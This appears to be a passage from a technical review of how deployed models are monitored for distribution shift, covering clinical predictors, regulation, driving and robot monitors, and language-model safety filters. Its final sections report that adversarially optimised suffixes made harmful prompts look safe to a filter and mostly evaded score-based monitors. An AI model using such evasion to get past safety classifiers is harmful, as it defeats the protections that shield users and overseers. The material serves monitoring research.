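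Feng and colleagues also replayed the records of surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a false-alarm probability of 20%. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May, so detection took roughly half a year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these caused the shift.

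A version of the model that retrained itself every ten observations raised no alarm. This is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems, because monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, and its sample of "normal" data already included the months after May.

In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues ask what such a monitor should test. It could check the model's average precision, which is easy to explain but slow to reveal a problem in one group. It could check each of several chosen groups, which requires more data and a correction for multiple tests. The strictest option checks that no prediction is overconfident by more than a tolerance δ:

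s · (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. A prediction of 0.80 for patients whose true risk is 0.60 is overconfident by 0.20, and so is a prediction of 0.10 when the true risk is 0.30. This test can react sooner, but a violation in a tiny group is enough to trigger it, and the model may have been overconfident there from the start.

Randomising treatment removes the bias directly. A hospital could randomise follow-up appointments, as in the paper's example of a model that predicts readmission, but could hardly randomise antibiotics for suspected sepsis. It could instead withhold the model's prediction for a few randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical, so that doctors treat them as they would have without the prediction.

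### What regulators require

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-wrote both of Feng's papers, but the papers are not FDA policy. The agency's own documents are more general. Principles it published with Health Canada in 2021 call for monitoring deployed models, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure performance in real use. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, although the FDA can order surveillance of certain devices under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

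For planned changes, the FDA has accepted "predetermined change control plans" under guidance finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer describes in advance what it may change, how it will test each change and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover retraining after an alarm, but only within limits the manufacturer foresaw. Subasri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the rules still did not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation.

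In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written monitoring plan. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that month, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. In the original Act, these products included medical devices.

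None of these documents sets a maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate, so manufacturers and hospitals have to choose both themselves. The closest rule is the AI Act's general 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident, but that period starts when the provider learns of the incident, however long the model had been failing.

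## Evidence from robots, vehicles and language-model safety filters

A runtime monitor checks a machine while it operates. In a car travelling at 100 km/h, it has only seconds to confirm a problem, whereas hospital staff can take days to confirm that a classifier has deteriorated. Every response to an alarm also carries a risk. An emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who suddenly has to take over needs time to understand the situation. False alarms also do harm because each unnecessary intervention makes the car's perception system less available (*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 2025).

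### An emergency brake in simulated rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tests a runtime monitor for an emergency brake in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, the car approaches a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. One neural network estimates the distance from 20 camera images a second, and another controls the brakes. The distance network was trained only on images with light rain. Heavier rain affects only the images, but in one published run it raised the network's error from about half a metre to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

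The monitor scores how strange each image is and ranks that score among those of 2,040 calibration images to get a conformal p-value. One version uses an autoencoder to generate several approximate copies of the image and scores each copy by its distance from the original. The other converts the image to a point and measures the point's distance from the centre of the normal images. Both versions then combine p-values in a conformal martingale.

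An ordinary martingale fails on video because images taken 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, and this dependence makes the wealth grow even in normal weather. The second version therefore uses only the bets from the latest 5 to 20 images. This keeps the wealth from growing indefinitely but loses the anytime-valid guarantee, so the threshold has to be set by experiment.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes, 92 of them with heavy rain, and tried six settings of each version.

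| Version | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Missed shifts in 92 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from an autoencoder | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.88 to 0.99 seconds |
| Distance from the centre | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.60 to 1.04 seconds |

At its initial speed, the car covers 15 to 29 metres before the alarm. That leaves room to brake if the rain starts early in the approach.

There is less evidence on false alarms. If every episode lasts seven seconds, as one published example does, the 108 normal episodes total less than 13 minutes of driving. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3.4% per episode, or one false alarm every three and a half minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by a search and do not mention testing them on separate episodes. With 20 copies, the autoencoder version takes 75 milliseconds per image, which is too slow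 to keep up with the camera.

In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, and the car crashed in 69 of them. In the other 36, the monitor correctly detected unfamiliar images, but they did not cause a crash.

### One odd image or a changed stream

In one normal episode, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reproduced poorly. The p-values fell, then recovered once the sign was out of view. The autoencoder version reacted more strongly because all of its p-values at that moment came from the same odd image, while the other version's window still contained ordinary images from before the sign.

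A single strange image may be a rare event under normal conditions or the first sign of a shift, and no test can distinguish the two from that image alone. Even a rare event can be dangerous. A car that meets a fallen tree has to react at once, whether or not fallen trees have become more common. This requires an anomaly detector, which evaluates each input separately. A shift detector needs several inputs, and its alarms are more useful for decisions between journeys, such as grounding a fleet, replacing a camera or retraining a model.

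### Guessing which image is newer

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that takes one random image from each episode, such as an aircraft's trip along a runway, because images from the same episode are too alike to count as separate evidence. A neural network learns to tell older images from more recent ones. The detector then pairs each new image with an old one held out of its training data, and the network predicts which is newer. After each prediction, the new image joins the recent training data, so the network can learn what has changed.

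If nothing has changed, the network has an even chance of being right. The detector bets on right guesses with the wealth

M_n = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

where S is the number of right guesses among n. A right guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which average 1. The alarm comes at a wealth of 100, for a false-alarm probability of 1%. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 episodes, even if every guess is right. The wealth shrinks on average if the network is right less than 62% of the time, so this fixed bet can miss a subtle shift that a smaller stake would detect.

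Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft that use a camera to steer along a runway. The network that estimated the aircraft's position was trained only on clear mornings, and the shift was from day to night. The table shows averages over 100 trials.

| Method | Episodes until the alarm | Shifts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 |
| Conformal martingale on learned features | 37.44 | 1 |
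| Conformal martingale on raw images | 161.18 | 34 |

An average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network's predictions must have been right nearly every time. When the simulated camera was askew, the alarm took 21.8 episodes. A single aircraft might need days to complete that many episodes, but a large fleet could complete them within an hour.

The detector raised a false alarm in 2 of 300 trials without a shift, which is consistent with the 1% limit. Luo and colleagues' proof of that limit has a gap. It requires the guesses to be exchangeable, but the bet is fair only if each guess has an even chance of being correct given all the earlier ones. If the guesses were either all correct or all incorrect, each with probability one half, they would be exchangeable, but the false-alarm probability would be 50%. In practice, the danger is that the old images may be unrepresentative,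 as with any fixed reference sample.

They also tested the detector on a real robot that floats on a granite table and docks at a printed target. After each episode, they covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The detector raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. This was a single run, and if the target had worn out within 12 episodes, the robot would have failed before any alarm was possible.

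### Telling a worn camera from a new runway

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run two recency tests side by side to identify the cause of a shift. One test uses the camera images, and the other the system's outputs, such as the aircraft's deviation from the centreline. A worn camera should change only the images, and the remedy is to replace it. A new airport should change both, because its runway looks different and has a different width, and the remedy is to collect more data and retrain.

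In simulation, the alarm came after an average of 14.92 samples for added image noise and 21.73 for a new airport. Conformal martingales needed 38.10 and 62.80 samples, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm or named the wrong cause in 100 repeats. The diagnosis depends on a worn camera leaving the distribution of outputs unchanged. Heavier noise could distort the estimated deviations, and engineers might then retrain the model when they should replace the camera.

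A monitor can also miss a shift by pooling outcomes that change in opposite directions. Kurečka and colleagues describe a robot on a line whose moves should succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is still 0.75, so a count of all successes doesn't reveal the shift. A gambler who bets only on moves to the right can multiply their wealth by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. This bet is fair under the robot's model, but in the wind it increases the gambler's wealth from 1 to 20 after about 67 bets.

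### Predicting danger instead of novelty

Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to accidents. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. The cart moved very differently than it had in training, but the network still kept the pole upright under many of the new settings.

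They measured safety in these simulations by the smallest margin over 20 steps:

ρ = min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|), at its lowest over the 20 steps

The margin is negative if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. The monitor they propose predicts a machine's coming movements and the margin that these would leave. They tested it on two race cars, where it had to predict collisions with obstacles. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor puts an interval around ρ. It adjusts the interval's error allowance δ_t after every step, a method called adaptive conformal prediction:

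δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the latest interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the allowance and widens the next interval. For any data, shifted or not, the share of misses after T steps differs from δ by at most

(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With δ and δ₁ at 0.10 and γ at 0.05, this bound is 19/T. An emergency stop lasting 140 images could therefore have misses in up to 24% of them without violating the guarantee. The bound falls below 0.01 only after 1,900 images, or 95 seconds at 20 images a second. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the positions of all obstacles without error, an assumption that failed in the simulated rain.

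*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports monitoring danger directly. The novelty of camera images barely helped predict whether a planned path would stray more than two metres from an expert's path or cause a new collision. A monitor trained on labelled planning errors predicted those errors well, but some are easy to predict. The driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because they are common in turns and rare on straight roads.

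False alarms are still a serious obstacle for monitors that judge every plan or image. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that compare a driving model's planned path with its written reasoning. Depending on the version, the monitors raised between 18 and 44 false alarms on 91 safe plans. If those plans were typical, a car that makes ten plans a second would have two to five false alarms every second. *EvoEye* (2026) was tested on Baidu's Apollo driving software in CARLA, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. It gave median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds in its two kinds of scenario. If the 5% rate applies to single images, a car would have frequent false alarms unless the software combined evidence over time.

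Results on a real robot are more encouraging, though for a different task. *RoboMonitor* (2026) detects failed steps, whatever their cause. In 40 reel-packing trials, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries. Because there were only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for packing, but a car at 90 km/h travels five metres in that time.

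Many robot monitors set their threshold from recorded runs in which the robot succeeded. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this and allows false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. That limit holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and runs of an unfamiliar task are not. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the calibration therefore guarantees neither that the monitor will detect failures nor that it will avoid false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions.

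For aircraft, a monitor can be only part of the case for certification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some certification objectives. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes continuously evaluating the model's performance in applications whose failure would do limited harm. It cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, whose second edition dates from March 2024.

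### Filters for language-model prompts

A safety filter is a classifier that scores the prompts people send to a language model, so that the service can block harmful ones. True labels seldom arrive in time to show that the filter has become less accurate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the scores alone can reveal a shift. It used two small filters, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones built on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

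Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from an altered collection. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a reference window of the first 100 or 200 scores with an equally long window of recent scores. Leong took the largest value in each of 50 unchanged streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these 50 maxima. Combining four filters, five kinds of alteration, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 tests.

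The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 tests (86.8%). To succeed, it had to raise an alarm after the shift and none on a paired stream with no shift. It eventually raised an alarm on every altered stream, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms. In 68 tests it raised an alarm before the shift, and in 45 it raised one on the paired stream, with both errors occurring in 7 tests. In successful tests with the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

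On the paired streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. At these rates, a service that screens a million prompts a day would have about 40 to 200 false alarms daily. The true rates are uncertain because one of the 50 streams used to set each threshold contained the same prompts as the paired streams.

### Why an alarm does not show lost accuracy

The altered prompts were mostly harmful, while all the prompts before them were harmless. The largest change was therefore in P(Y), and even a filter that still worked perfectly would have triggered the alarm. If a filter scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic roughly equals the share of harmful prompts in the window. In one test the threshold was 0.292, so the alarm would come after 30 harmful prompts in a window of 100. DeBERTa's average delays, between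 24 and 37 prompts, are close to this.

An attack that fools the filter may be undetectable from its scores. Leong also streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa rate them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs because most of the new scores looked like those of harmless prompts. The sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, and long prompts lost their suffix when the software shortened them. But any monitor that uses only the attacked filter's scores would have the same problem.

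Harmless text can also cause alarms. One of the five collections contained long texts with harmful passages hidden in them, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each, so the filters received nothing harmful from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitors still raised alarms, after average delays of 25 to 47 prompts.

Attacks may make up only a small part of real traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of harmful prompts, the window-based Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected at least 80% of streams only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at a 4% share, after about 930 prompts. With 12% harmful prompts, CUSUM detected every stream after an average of 88 prompts, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 55% after an average of 1,421.

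### When normal traffic is mixed

Leong set his original thresholds on one collection of harmless prompts, but people also ask a language model for code, stories and long conversations. He therefore built a mixed stream of 3,768 prompts from public collections, all of which DeBERTa scored as harmless. On this stream, the window-based monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After he reset the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%.

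The test may understate the problem because Leong removed the prompts that DeBERTa scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A real service would receive such prompts, and their high scores would make the stream even less like the original reference. The test also covered only one filter and used public collections in place of live traffic. It is unclear whether CUSUM performs better, because its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

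### Weights that stopped adapting

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt each filter without new labels. Each filter returns a set of possible labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time, and it abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. Leong reweighted 300 old prompts by estimated density ratios and recalculated the cut-off for including a label. The table shows how often the sets contained the true label when the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful ones.

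| Filter | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.910 | 0.395 | 0.785 | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 0.880 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.890 | 0.175 | 0.190 | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.915 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 300 |

For three of the four filters, the weights had almost no effect. The method estimates them with a logistic regression that separates old prompts from new ones, using the filter's internal representation of each prompt. This representation has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with few prompts the regression can separate the two groups perfectly. It then gives every old prompt almost no chance of being new, and every weight falls to the minimum of 0.1, which is equivalent to using no weights.

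An effective sample size of 300 out of 300 is a sign of failure here, although it would normally suggest that the old data cover the new cases well. Engineers should therefore also check how many weights have reached the minimum.

The regression finds differences even where none exist. Leong split harmless prompts at random, so there was no shift, and ran the regression on Text-Moderation's representations of them. It classified 94% of its training data correctly but did little better than chance on other prompts. About 30% of the weights still reached the minimum.

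Using principal component analysis to reduce the representations to 32 numbers restored the adaptation for two filters on a collection of real jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its rules. The share of sets that contained the true label rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. When the representations were reduced to 128 numbers instead, the weights collapsed again.

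These improvements are weaker evidence than the collapse. The 300 old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so even with correct density ratios, the old prompts could not have shown how the filter scores harmful ones. In addition, a set that contains both labels always includes the true label, and Leong did not measure how often the filters returned such sets.
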